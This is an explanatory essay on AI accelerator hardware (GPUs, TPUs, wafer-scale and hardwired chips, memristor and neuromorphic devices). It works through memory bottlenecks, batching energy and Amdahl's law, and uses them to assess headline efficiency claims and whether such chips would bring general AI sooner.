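# Neuromorphic, memristor and probabilistic chips, and whether they bring general AI sooner

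## What chips contribute to AI, and what a shorter path would mean

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and most of them run on graphics processing units (GPUs), programmable chips that were first built to draw images and carry out thousands of simple calculations at once. GPUs are a type of accelerator, a chip that does one family of computations faster or with less energy than a general-purpose processor. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) puts the GPU share of AI-accelerator revenue at roughly 80%. Google's TPUs and other digital chips make up most of the rest.

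Three families of chip depart further from this design. Neuromorphic chips are organised like nervous tissue, and their units usually have memory beside them and communicate through brief electrical signals called spikes. Memristor chips store numbers as the electrical resistance of tiny devices and calculate by passing currents through them. Probabilistic chips contain circuits that fluctuate between 0 and 1 with controllable odds, and use those fluctuations to draw random samples.

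Some supporters of these chips expect them to bring general AI sooner, or think general AI is impossible without them. Judging these claims requires knowing how good the chips are, and having some idea of what holds general AI back and whether a better chip would help.

### What a neural network needs from a chip

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights from data, and inference runs the finished model. Both consist mostly of matrix multiplication. Each layer holds a grid of weights, multiplies the incoming numbers by the weights in each row, adds up the products, and passes the sums to the next layer. The basic step, called a multiply-accumulate, multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum. A 4,096 by 4,096 grid holds about 16.8 million weights and requires as many multiply-accumulates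 for every list that passes through. Most of these steps do not depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of arithmetic units working in parallel is well suited to them.

The chip also has to store the weights. According to *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), NVIDIA's H100, a 2022 GPU that researchers still use for much of their measuring, has about 34 MB of registers right next to the arithmetic units, 50 MB of cache on the chip, and 80 GB of slower memory in separate stacks alongside. A model with billions of weights fits only in the 80 GB, so the chip must move the weights to the arithmetic units each time it uses them. Patel and Singh give 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for fetching 64 bits from off-chip memory, against a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation. Those figures come from an old manufacturing process, but the gap has not closed as arithmetic has improved. Moving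 the data often takes more time and energy than calculating with it, a problem known as the memory bottleneck.

### One token on a GPU

A language model writes one token, which is a word or part of a word, at a time. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Chen (2026) timed this for Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with about 8 billion weights. The weights take up 16.06 GB at two bytes each.

The GPU first processes the user's whole prompt at once and saves intermediate results for each token in the key-value cache, so it doesn't have to repeat the work. To write the next token, it passes the numbers representing the latest token through the model's 32 layers. In each layer, it reads that layer's weights from the big memory, multiplies by them, and uses the saved results from the key-value cache. A final matrix produces a score for every possible next token, and the software picks one. The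 GPU repeats this cycle for each new token, and it has to read all 16 GB of weights again each time because the on-chip cache is hundreds of times too small to hold them.

That reading sets a minimum time. With 2,048 tokens of context the cache adds about 0.27 GB, and the H100 can read 3,350 GB a second:

(16.06 GB + 0.27 GB) ÷ 3,350 GB/s ≈ 4.88 milliseconds per token, or about 205 tokens a second.

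The arithmetic takes far less time. Eight billion multiply-accumulates are 16 billion operations, which take 0.016 milliseconds at the H100's peak of about 989 trillion operations a second. The arithmetic units could therefore be busy about 0.3% of the time when the chip serves one user.

Chen measured 16.13 milliseconds using ordinary PyTorch software, more than three times the minimum, partly because the CPU has to start about 300 small programs on the GPU for every token. When Chen recorded this sequence once and let the GPU replay it, a similar model, Qwen-2.5-7B, ran 1.26 times as fast, which still leaves most of the gap.

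The time per token grows in proportion to the size of the model. A model that filled all 80 GB of an H100 would need about 24 milliseconds per token, or 42 tokens a second, by the calculation in Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*. The largest models do not fit on a single chip. Kimi K3, a model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active for any one token, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 5.6 TB. NVIDIA lists its current Rubin GPU at 288 GB of memory, with a memory bandwidth of 19.2 TB/s, nearly six times the H100's. Holding the weights would still take twenty of these GPUs, and the links between them would become another bottleneck.

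### Why batching changes the energy per token

Since the arithmetic units have so much time to spare, operators serve many requests together. The GPU loads each weight once and uses it for all of them. This is batching, and Olin-Ammentorp describes its effect on the energy per token with a simple relation:

E(b) = (mb + k)/b = m + k/b

Here b is the number of requests in the batch, k is the energy each pass uses regardless of batch size (mainly for loading weights), and m is the extra energy for each request. As b grows, each token's share of k shrinks, and the total energy per token approaches m.

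Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured the energy for Llama-3.1-8B on a single H100. Values of about 4.0 joules for k and 0.03 joules for m fit the measurements closely:

| Requests in the batch | Shared cost k/b (J) | Own cost m (J) | Formula (J per token) | Verma's measurement (J per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.03 | 4.03 | 4.03 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
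| 64 | 0.063 | 0.03 | 0.093 | 0.091 |

The same model on the same chip uses 1/44 as much energy per token. The k in this fit also includes the roughly 69 watts that the GPU draws when idle, which Verma did not subtract. GPU power typically grows much less than output as requests are added, so *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) warns against treating energy per token as a property of the model alone.

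A rival chip that kept every weight permanently beside the arithmetic would bring k down to zero. If m stayed the same, the chip would use about 1/130 as much energy per token as an H100 serving one request, but about a third as much as an H100 serving 64.

Batching has limits. Each request needs its own key-value cache. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind engineers, calculates that for the older LLaMA 2-13B, a cache of 8,192 tokens takes 6.7 GB, so four of them take more memory than the model's 26 GB of weights. Batching also helps little when prompts are long and answers are short. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) reports that, for answers of ten tokens, the advantage of a batch of 16 over a single request fell from 6.31-fold to 1.17-fold as the context grew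 from 512 to about 4,000 tokens. Larger batches also make each user wait longer for the next token. Some machines, such as a robot that runs its own model, have no other users' requests to batch. The human brain doesn't batch requests either, but Olin-Ammentorp points out that it is still efficient. Chips that put memory and arithmetic together have their best chance in settings like these.

### Training and inference strain a chip differently

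In training and in reading a prompt, the text already exists, so the chip can process thousands of tokens at once and use each weight it loads for all of them. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* estimates that an H100 must process about 298 tokens per pass before its matrix multiplications are limited by the speed of arithmetic rather than memory. Training normally uses far more tokens per pass than that, while generating text one token at a time uses far fewer.

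Training needs much more storage than inference. For a model with 13 billion weights, the same textbook estimates about 40 GB for the weights, 100 GB for the records kept by the procedure that adjusts them, and around 2.5 TB for the intermediate results needed to compute the adjustments. Inference needs one 26 GB copy of the weights plus the caches. Training also rewrites the weights at every step, while inference only reads them. A memory that is efficient to read but slow or unreliable to write could therefore work well for inference but poorly for training.

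A claim that a chip runs AI more efficiently may apply only to inference, not to training. Inference gains can still make training more efficient, because developers now train models partly by having them generate many attempts at a problem and rewarding the good ones. Generating those attempts takes most of the computation in that process.

### General capability comes in degrees

General capability means the ability to do most intellectual tasks as well as skilled people. "Most" and "skilled" are both open to interpretation, and researchers have proposed different ways to define the idea more precisely.

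In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) took a well-educated adult as the standard, which is a lower bar than matching skilled people across the professions. They scored models on ten abilities, worth ten points each. GPT-4 (2023) got 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 (2025) got 57. Newer models have since overtaken both, but the scores show how uneven progress can be. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a profile instead of a total score, which would record what share of a representative sample of adults a system beats on each of ten mental faculties. Other schemes grade breadth, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) contrasts an older one that has two levels, narrow and general, with a newer one that has five.

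All of these depend on somebody's choice of tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, which is often chosen by the people claiming success. This problem has no clean solution. General AI therefore has a separate date for each threshold, and a new chip could move some of those dates without moving others.

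Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their ten faculties, partly because it depends on hardware, but they still want it measured, since a system that fixes a bug in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. Hendrycks and colleagues count speed as one of their ten abilities, so on their scale a faster chip could directly have given GPT-5 the seven points it lacked for speed. It is much less clear whether a faster chip would have helped with its missing memory.

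### How a better chip could bring the date forward

Most obviously, new chips could make the same algorithms cheaper to run. A laboratory with a fixed budget could then train a larger model, run more experiments, or let a model reason for longer over each problem. GPUs already deliver gains of this kind. NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin system needs a quarter as many GPUs for training as the previous generation and a tenth of the cost per token in inference. NVIDIA selected the workloads behind these figures, and the training figure is a projection. Still, they suggest how quickly GPUs are improving, and an unconventional chip has to beat the GPUs on sale when it arrives rather than those available when its design began.

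A new chip could also make a previously impractical algorithm usable. The computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the phrase "hardware lottery" to describe how research ideas win because they suit the available machines. Olin-Ammentorp applies it to language models, whose training method happened to run well on parallel chips, so that training took years rather than millennia. Other methods may have lost because the right machine didn't exist. Olin-Ammentorp would rather see brain-inspired engineering focus on dense, inexpensive memory and on chips that learn as they operate than on cheaper multiply-accumulates, which industry is already pursuing hard. Making a new algorithm practical could bring a larger gain than cheaper computation, but the evidence is weaker, because somebody also has to find the algorithm and show that it leads to more capable systems.

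Finally, a chip could lift a hard limit on power or supply. This differs from a fall in price, because a laboratory may have the money and still be unable to get the electricity or the parts. Patel and Singh cite projections by the International Energy Agency that data-centre consumption will rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to about 950 in 2030, and that a shortage of the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips will last at least until the end of 2027. A chip that did more per watt, or did not need that kind of memory, would allow more growth, but only if the limit it lifted was holding back growth and the new chip did not face a shortage of its own.

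### When the chip is better and the date stays put

A chip can be better without any of this happening. In a small example from Chen's measurements, the H100 generated Llama tokens only 4.3 times as fast as the L4, a cheaper NVIDIA GPU, despite having eleven times the memory bandwidth. Software overhead that hardly mattered on the L4 took up much of the time on the H100.

The gain is also smaller for a data centre as a whole, because other equipment uses energy too. Accelerators account for 50 to 70% of a data centre's energy use, according to *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026). If they used no energy and everything else stayed the same, the data centre would do between two and just over three times as much work per joule.

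Even a large gain for the whole system may not bring general AI sooner. The chip may excel at work that has little to do with general capability, such as running a small model in a sensor. It may reach mass production after general AI has been built, and then it would only lower the cost. Progress may also be limited by a lack of good training data, or by the need for an idea that nobody has had yet. More computation could still help people search for that idea, but in that case a tenfold improvement in hardware might bring general AI only a few months sooner, or no sooner at all.

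## What a claim of "1,000 times more efficient" compares

A figure such as "1,000 times more efficient" is a ratio, and it depends heavily on which two numbers the developers chose to compare. They may have compared the energy of two multiplications or the electricity use of two data centres. They may have measured both numbers, or calculated one of them for a chip that nobody has built. Two results that made the news in July 2026 show how much these choices matter: one about a chip "478 times faster" than a GPU, and one about "10,000 times fewer calculations".

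### Levels of comparison and kinds of support

The narrowest comparison covers a single operation, such as one multiply-accumulate. A chip-level comparison adds the chip's memory and the circuits that move data around it. A system-level comparison also counts the host processor that feeds the chip, external memory, the links between chips, and cooling. The widest comparison measures the energy each machine needs to finish the same task equally well, such as producing a working fix for a software bug.

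Gains are usually smaller for the whole system than for a single operation, because each level adds parts that the new chip does not improve. The gain for a finished task can be smaller or larger than the gain for the system. If a chip uses a tenth of the energy per token but can only run a weaker model, which needs three times as many tokens to solve a problem, the tenfold gain falls to about 3.3-fold. If the chip instead makes a better algorithm practical, the gain for the task could exceed the gain for the system.

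How a figure was obtained matters as much as its size. A measured result comes from a working chip. A simulated result comes from a software model of a chip, which engineers often build from measurements of a few real parts. A projected result is an extrapolation to a chip that does not exist yet. For example, Peking University (2025) reported that an analogue memristor chip could process data 1,000 times faster than an H100, but only "with future improvements", so the figure is a projection. Engineers routinely simulate chips because manufacturing is expensive, but a simulation includes only the losses and faults that its builders thought of.

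### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as that part's share of the job allows. The same reasoning works for energy. Let p be the share of a task's energy that goes to the part a new chip improves, and let s be the number of times cheaper that part becomes. The remaining share, 1 − p, stays as it was. The overall gain is then:

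G = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a task uses 100 joules, 70 of them on arithmetic, and a new chip can do that arithmetic with 1/10,000 of the energy. The arithmetic then uses 0.007 joules, but the other 30 joules remain, so the task uses 30.007 joules and is about 3.3 times more efficient. Even if the arithmetic used no energy, the gain would still round to 3.3.

| Share of energy in the improved part | Overall gain if that part becomes 10,000 times cheaper |
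|---|---|
| 70% | 3.3 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 99 |
| 99.9% | 909 |
| 99.99% | 5,000 |

For the whole task to become 1,000 times cheaper, about 99.91% of its energy would have to go to the improved part.

The law assumes that the rest of the energy use stays the same, which is only roughly true. Cooling needs less energy when the chips give off less heat. But an analogue chip needs extra circuits to convert digital numbers into voltages and the resulting currents back into digital numbers.

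### Choices that inflate a ratio

The easiest way to get a large ratio is to compare the new chip with a weak GPU. Even the H100 is far behind NVIDIA's current Rubin GPU, and many papers use GPUs older than the H100. Researchers can also get a large ratio by running a good GPU inefficiently, for example with the ordinary software that slowed the H100 in Chen's tests.

Batch size can make a bigger difference than either. Going by Verma's measurements, a rival chip that used 0.04 joules per token would be 100 times as efficient as an H100 serving one request, but only 2.3 times as efficient as an H100 serving 64 at once.

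Other choices make the new chip look better than it would in general use:

- The model may be so small that it fits entirely on the new chip, which avoids the memory traffic of a large model. The start-up Extropic's 10,000-fold figure for probabilistic chips, for instance, comes from a small image-generation task.
- The new chip may give less accurate answers, or use less precise numbers than the GPU had to.
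- The energy total may leave out conversion between analogue and digital signals, or the host processor that prepares the data and does whatever the new chip can't.
- The task may suit only one side. A chip designed around a single calculation should beat a GPU at that calculation, but the GPU can also do thousands of others.

These choices can be legitimate. Early chips are too small to run large models, and a robot that runs its own model does have a batch size of one. A chip may be 100 times more efficient in the robot but offer little benefit in a data centre.

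### The brain-surface chip

Chik (2026) reported in *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* that a memristor chip from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences could reconstruct a brain's surface in under half a second. The GPU in the comparison was NVIDIA's A100, which dates from 2020.

The task is to turn an MRI scan into a mesh of points that follows the brain's folds. The method starts with a rough surface. A neural network calculates which way each point should move, a solver moves the points a small step, and the cycle repeats. Researchers call this combination a neural dynamical system. Large steps cause errors and small steps take a long time, so the solver tries a step size, estimates the error, and retries with a smaller one if the error exceeds a set tolerance. Searching for a step size takes up much of the time on a digital chip.

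Maier (2026) explains in *Turning a Flaw into Feature* how the new chip avoids most of it. The chip uses phase-change memristors, whose resistance depends on how much of their material is crystalline. Some hold the network's weights and use electrical currents to multiply by them. In others, the conductance drifts after programming. Engineers normally treat this drift as a defect because it corrupts stored numbers, but it is predictable enough for the team to use the drifting value as the step size. Physical changes in the material then carry out the search that digital circuits would otherwise perform.

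The abstract of *A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (2026) gives 2.12 milliseconds for one iteration and a lead of 50.38 to 478.18 times over the A100 for the whole calculation. It bases that lead on "hardware measurements and simulations", so the comparison relies partly on simulation, not only on timing a finished machine against a GPU.

Most of the spread between 50 and 478 seems to come from the error tolerance. Maier gives times for the GPU and the chip at different tolerances, along with a time for FreeSurfer, an established software package that runs on ordinary processors. Dividing the times gives very different gains for the same chip:

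| Alternative | Its time | Memristor chip's time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, strictest tolerance | 21 s | 426 ms | about 49 |
| A100, loosest tolerance | 1.8 s | 3.8 ms | about 474 |
| FreeSurfer on 16 processor cores | about 12,000 s | 426 ms | about 28,000 |

Maier does not say which GPU time belongs to which tolerance, but this pairing comes close to the published 50 and 478. If it is right, the headline figure applies when the solver is allowed errors a million times larger than in the strictest setting. Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world's first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026) reports good accuracy scores for the surfaces, but 478 is a fair figure only if those scores hold at the loosest setting.

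The new chip's lead is much smaller against other chips designed for this kind of calculation. Peking University reports that it is 3.82 to 36.27 times as fast as those chips and uses 11.75 to 24.73 times less power. These are probably the most informative figures, because both sides are specialised. They are also the only figures for power, since the comparison with the A100 covers only speed. The manufacturing process put the new chip at a disadvantage, because the team used a 40-nanometre process, which is much older than the A100's.

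A hospital would care about the total time from scan to finished surface. *SimCortex v2* (2026) gives timings for several methods of reconstructing brain surfaces, including CortexODE, which also uses a neural network to move a surface step by step. Calculating the movement took CortexODE 0.784 seconds, but the full process took 24.150 seconds because the scan needs a lot of preparation first. Making that calculation 478 times faster would reduce the total to 23.37 seconds, a saving of about 3%. Ma, Li and colleagues reported under 5 seconds for their own pipeline in *CortexODE* (2022), so even an "end-to-end" time depends on which preparation steps the researchers count and which machine they use.

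Little of the gain would carry over to language models. A standard language model has a fixed number of layers and no step size to search for. The networks on the memristor chip are also tiny. The largest weight grid Maier describes is 128 by 128, or 16,384 weights, and Llama-3.1-8B would need about 490,000 grids of that size. At two bytes per weight, one grid takes 32 kilobytes and fits easily in a GPU's on-chip cache, so this task hardly tests the memory bottleneck that slows language models. Multiplying inside the memory could still help language models, but the 478-fold figure doesn't measure how much.

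Peking University's headline about matching the speed of the human brain refers to the time for one step of the calculation, not to how well the chip can think. That step now takes less time than the tens of milliseconds over which neural activity unfolds.

### The report of 10,000 times fewer calculations

The other result comes from a device modelled on the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement. Northwestern Engineering's *AI Gets a Cerebellum* (2026) describes it as a memtransistor, a single component that combines memory with a transistor. Its response to repeated signals slowly strengthens when the voltage is applied in one direction, and starts strong then fades when the voltage is reversed. The two responses balance while the input stays regular, but an unexpected input upsets the balance. The researchers used this imbalance to detect irregular heartbeats in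 electrocardiogram (ECG) recordings, with more than 98% accuracy and within a fifth of a heartbeat.

Sangwan, Raman and colleagues (2026) report "10,000-fold fewer operations than existing silicon-based approaches" in *Cerebellum-Inspired Memtransistors Enable Emergent Differentiation for Hardware-Efficient Novelty Detection*. According to Live Science's *New AI chip mimics the human brain's capacity for split-second motor control*, the researchers measured how individual memtransistors responded to electrical pulses, then used those measurements to simulate a network of them. They gave the same ECG data to a standard transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, and compared the two. The devices were real, but the network that detected the heartbeats was simulated, so "chip" overstates what the researchers built.

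The figure is also based on the number of operations, not the energy they use. A pulse through a memtransistor and a multiply-accumulate on a digital chip may use different amounts of energy. If each memtransistor operation used 100 times as much energy as a digital one, the 10,000-fold saving in operations would be a 100-fold saving in energy. Mark Hersam, who co-led the study, told Live Science that real performance would depend on the speed and size of the devices, which the group has not yet scaled to the level of commercial silicon chips.

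Speed only slightly more than doubled, probably in part because any detector has to wait for enough of the heartbeat to arrive, however little computation it does.

A transformer also uses a lot of computation to detect an irregular heartbeat. Engineers already design systems for wearable devices that use much less, such as the one in *A Cascaded Quantized Spiking Neural Network for Real-Time ECG Arrhythmia Detection*, and a comparison with one of those would be a harder test. Accuracy is also a weak measure, because if one heartbeat in 100 were irregular, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate.

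Hersam told Live Science that the device is meant for the output layer of a larger spiking network. Even with a working version, the energy used by the other layers would limit the network's total savings (Amdahl's law).

The saving depends on the signal being mostly routine, like the signal from a heart monitor or a security camera. Language models can skip less work, because each new token depends on the ones before it and the model has to calculate every one. Some models, such as Kimi K3, already save work by using only a small share of their weights for each token. A new chip would have to save energy beyond what this method already saves.

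### A checklist for later figures

- What does the ratio count: operations, time, power or energy? Energy is power multiplied by time, so a chip that draws half the power for twice as long saves nothing.
- Does it cover an operation, a chip, a system or a finished task? For anything short of the system, find the improved part's share of the total and apply Amdahl's law.
- Did a working chip produce the result, or did some of it come from a simulation or a projection?
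- Which GPU is on the other side, how good was its software, and how many requests did it serve at once?
- Were the answers equally good on both sides, at the same setting that produced the headline figure?
- How large was the model, and would the advantage survive if the model no longer fitted on one chip?
- Is there a smaller ratio in the same paper, against a more similar competitor? That one is usually the better guide.

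## Digital chips built for neural networks

The GPU's closest rivals are also digital chips, and they run the same models with the same arithmetic. They differ from GPUs in how much software can control. Patel and Singh place accelerators on a scale from most programmable to most efficient. Each step toward efficiency fixes in hardware something that a program could previously change, so the chip does less work handling instructions and moving data but runs fewer kinds of program well.

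| Chip | What the design fixes | What it gives up | What it gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | Very little | Parallel speed | Runs any program |
| GPU | Many threads carry out the same instruction | Speed when threads need to do different things | Thousands of calculations at once |
| Google's TPU | Most of the work is matrix multiplication | Speed on other calculations | More arithmetic per watt and per area |
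| Groq, Cerebras, IBM NorthPole | Weights stay in memory on the chip | Room for large models | Fast generation |
| Etched | The model is a transformer | Other kinds of neural network | Less control circuitry |
| Taalas | The weights of one model | Every other model | Almost no movement of weights |

### How a TPU multiplies matrices

Google began using its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) in 2015. Its core is a systolic array, a square grid of simple cells that pass numbers to their neighbours on each clock tick. The first TPU had 256 by 256 cells, each able to do one multiply-accumulate per tick.

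*A Computational Model for Tensor Core Units* (2019) describes the procedure. The weights first move into the grid, one to a cell, and stay there. The inputs then enter from the left, with each row starting one tick after the row above. On every tick, each cell multiplies the input from its left by its own weight and adds the product to the sum from above. It passes the new sum down and the unchanged input to the right. Finished sums leave at the bottom.

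A grid of four cells is enough to follow this. Suppose the top row holds the weights 1 and 2, the bottom row holds 3 and 4, and two inputs go through, first (5, 6) and then (7, 8):

| Tick | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5×1 = 5 | | | |
| 2 | 7×1 = 7 | 5×2 = 10 | 5 + 6×3 = **23** | |
| 3 | | 7×2 = 14 | 7 + 8×3 = **31** | 10 + 6×4 = **34** |
| 4 | | | | 14 + 8×4 = **46** |

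The answers are (23, 34) and (31, 46). The array read each input from memory only once, although two cells used it, and never sent an unfinished sum back to memory. In the first TPU, 256 cells shared each input. The cells are also small, because they need no instructions of their own. *AI, Native Supercomputing and The Revival of Moore's Law* (2017) finds that a systolic array packs multiply-accumulate units more densely than a GPU or a mesh of small processors does.

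The weakness of a systolic array is that its cells can sit idle, as half did on average in the example. If no other job overlaps with this one, an array n cells wide that processes N inputs keeps an average share of N / (N + 2n − 2) of its cells busy. At n = 256, that is 0.2% for a single input, 11% for 64 and 80% for 2,000. Cells also go unused when the grid of weights doesn't match the size of the array. A 100 by 100 grid of weights fills only 15% of a 256 by 256 array. Systolic arrays therefore work best with large matrices and many inputs at once, as in training.

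In *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) tested the first TPU on six neural networks from Google's own services, against an Intel CPU and NVIDIA's K80 GPU from the same period. The TPU was on average 15 to 30 times as fast and did 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt. Some of this lead came from using 8-bit numbers where the K80 used 32-bit ones. Limits on response time also gave the TPU an advantage. One network had to answer within 7 milliseconds, which limited the GPU to batches of 16 and 37% of its top speed, while the TPU could run batches of 200. Slow memory still limited the TPU's speed on four of the six networks.

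GPUs have since gained their own matrix units, and most of that lead has gone. According to Patel and Singh's figures, Google's Ironwood TPU, available since late 2025, peaks at 2,307 trillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with about 2,250 trillion for NVIDIA's B200, the GPU generation before Rubin. Both have 192 GB of memory. Ironwood draws roughly 600 watts and the B200 up to 1,000, so the TPU's theoretical peak performance per watt is about 1.7 times as high. Rubin's memory is 2.6 times as fast as Ironwood's.

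These are manufacturers' specifications, and real performance can fall far short of them. Patel and Singh cite an independent test in which AMD's MI300X, a GPU with a stated peak of 1,307 trillion operations a second, reached only about 620 trillion because of immature software.

### Keeping the weights on the chip

A TPU keeps a large model's weights in separate memory, so it has the same bottleneck as a GPU when it generates text. The American companies Groq and Cerebras avoid this by storing weights in SRAM, a fast memory on the same chip as the arithmetic units. SRAM takes up much more area per bit than the memory beside a GPU, so each chip holds less data.

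| | H100 GPU | Groq's first chip | Cerebras WSE-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for weights | 80 GB | 0.23 GB | 44 GB |
| Reading speed (TB/s) | 3.35 | 80 | 21,000 |
| Chips needed to hold Kimi K3 (5.6 TB) | 70 | about 24,000 | 128 |

Cerebras makes each WSE-3 from a whole silicon wafer, giving the chip 57 times the area of an H100. It could read all 16 GB of Llama-3.1-8B's weights in less than a millionth of a second. If reading weights were the only limit, it could generate about 1.3 million tokens a second.

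The real speed is much lower. The software developer Willison (2024) reports in *Cerebras Inference* that the company's public demo replied at 1,833 tokens a second. That is about 30 times the speed Chen measured on an H100 with ordinary software, and nine times the H100's theoretical maximum for one user, but 1/700 of what the wafer's memory allows. Once memory is no longer the bottleneck, speed is limited by other delays, because the model's 32 layers still have to run one after another and results have to travel between cores.

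Patel and Singh report that Groq needs about 576 of its chips, in nine racks, to serve a Llama model with 70 billion weights. The chips hold 132 GB in total, less than the 140 GB the weights would need at two bytes each, so the system must store at least some weights in a smaller format. Each user gets about 300 tokens a second, roughly ten times the speed of an H100.

Groq's system uses 1 to 3 joules per token. If the energy use Verma measured for the 8-billion-weight Llama grew in proportion to model size, an H100-based system would use about 35 joules per token for a single request and 0.8 joules per token with 64 requests at once. By that rough estimate, Groq's system uses much less energy than a GPU serving one person, but no less than a GPU with a full batch. Its main advantage is speed for each user.

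IBM's NorthPole, a research chip from 2023, has 224 MB of memory on the chip and none outside it. IBM reported that the chip classified 25 times as many images per joule as NVIDIA's V100, a 2017 GPU made with a similar process. The image model fit on one chip. IBM spread a language model with 3 billion weights over 16 NorthPole cards, which generated each token in less than a millisecond.

The storage problem is worse for models like Kimi K3. Their weights are divided into many groups, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. With Kimi K3, more than 96% of that expensive SRAM would hold weights that aren't used for the current token. Cerebras can attach up to 1.2 petabytes of external memory, but weights stored there must be moved to the wafer before use. That is reasonable for training, where each load serves thousands of tokens, but generation loses the advantage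 of having the weights already on the wafer.

### One architecture, then one model

Etched, a start-up, is designing chips for transformers. Its chip needs to support only the operations transformers use, which leaves more room for arithmetic, but a different kind of model might run badly or not at all. In 2024 Etched advertised more than 500,000 tokens a second for a 70-billion-weight Llama on a server with eight chips. This was the company's own figure for total output, so it can't be compared with the per-user speeds above.

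Taalas, a Toronto company, went furthest. Its HC1 chip runs Llama-3.1-8B and no other base model, because the weights are part of the chip's wiring. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, the company's co-founder Bajic reports 17,000 tokens a second for each user, nearly ten times as fast as the best competitor, with a tenth of the power and a twentieth of the cost to build. When the electronics news site CNX Software (2026) tried the company's public demo, it got 15,000 to 16,000 tokens a second on typical questions, which is close to the advertised speed but was timed by the demo itself.

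According to CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026), Taalas put the HC1 at 73 times the speed of NVIDIA's H200, which would mean about 233 tokens a second for the GPU. Taalas measured that baseline itself. An H200 reading full-size, two-byte weights could reach at most about 300 tokens a second, so Taalas seems to have run the GPU well, but probably with weights of that size. The HC1 stores its weights in 3 and 6 bits, which Bajic acknowledges makes the answers somewhat worse. A GPU with 4-bit weights would read a quarter as much data, which could reduce the HC1's lead to about 20-fold.

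The energy saving also depends on batching. Taalas lists the HC1 with a 2.5-kilowatt server. If the whole server produced a single stream of 17,000 tokens a second, it would use 0.15 joules per token. Verma's figures for an H100 are 4.03 joules per token when serving one request and 0.091 when serving 64. If the Taalas server held ten chips with a stream each, it would use 0.015 joules per token, about a sixth of the batched H100's figure. Verma's figures leave out the rest of the GPU's server, so the real advantage would be larger.

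However, batching can't match the HC1's speed for a single user. A million-token chain of reasoning would take about four and a half hours at the speed Chen measured, nine minutes at Cerebras's speed and one minute on the HC1. Adding GPUs to serve other users would not shorten that time. If general AI depended on very long chains of reasoning, in which each step builds on the one before, such chips could help more than their energy figures suggest. So far Taalas has shown this speed only on a small model.

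Larger models would need many chips. CBINEWS puts the capacity of the second-generation chip, HC2, at about 20 billion weights, so Kimi K3 would need 140 of them, each wired differently. Taalas's figure of 12,000 tokens a second for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, comes from a simulation, according to The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*.

Users of the HC1 can change the context length and add adapters, which are small sets of adjustable weights, on top of the fixed ones. They can't retrain the model itself, so the chip can't be used for ordinary training. It could still generate the practice attempts used to train another model, but a developer who wanted those attempts to come from the latest version of the model in training would need a new chip after every update.

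### What the leading models run on

Developers often don't disclose which chips trained a particular model. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* notes that Epoch AI's database of notable models gives the training hardware for only 38% of closed models. There is better evidence about each developer's whole stock of chips:

- **Google DeepMind** uses TPUs for both training and inference, according to Epoch AI.
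- **OpenAI** runs mostly on NVIDIA GPUs. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), its capacity at the end of 2025 comes to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on how many 8-bit operations a chip can do per second.
- **Anthropic** divides its work between NVIDIA GPUs, TPUs and Trainium, a chip designed by Amazon. Epoch AI thinks Trainium2 plausibly made up more than half of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025. Patel and Singh report that a Trainium2 cluster of roughly 500,000 chips trains and serves its Claude models.

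The mix of chips is becoming more varied. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) reports that OpenAI has agreed to use 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, more than the 1.9 gigawatts of total capacity it had at the end of 2025. OpenAI will also get 750 megawatts of inference capacity from Cerebras by 2028, partly for reasoning models with long outputs, according to Patel and Singh. Anthropic is adding up to 2 gigawatts of GPUs from AMD, according to AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026).

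Roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity comes from chips other than GPUs. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* estimates that Google holds about 25% of all the capacity sold since 2022, and that TPUs make up about three quarters of Google's share, or about 19% of the total. Amazon had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, equivalent to about 0.9 million H100s. That is nearly 5% of the world total, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* puts at about 20 million H100 equivalents. Huawei's Ascend chips would raise the non-GPU share further.

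These shares are approximate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The count also relies on peak speeds from specifications, and Epoch AI warns that chips with the same peak speed can differ in usefulness because of their memory or software.

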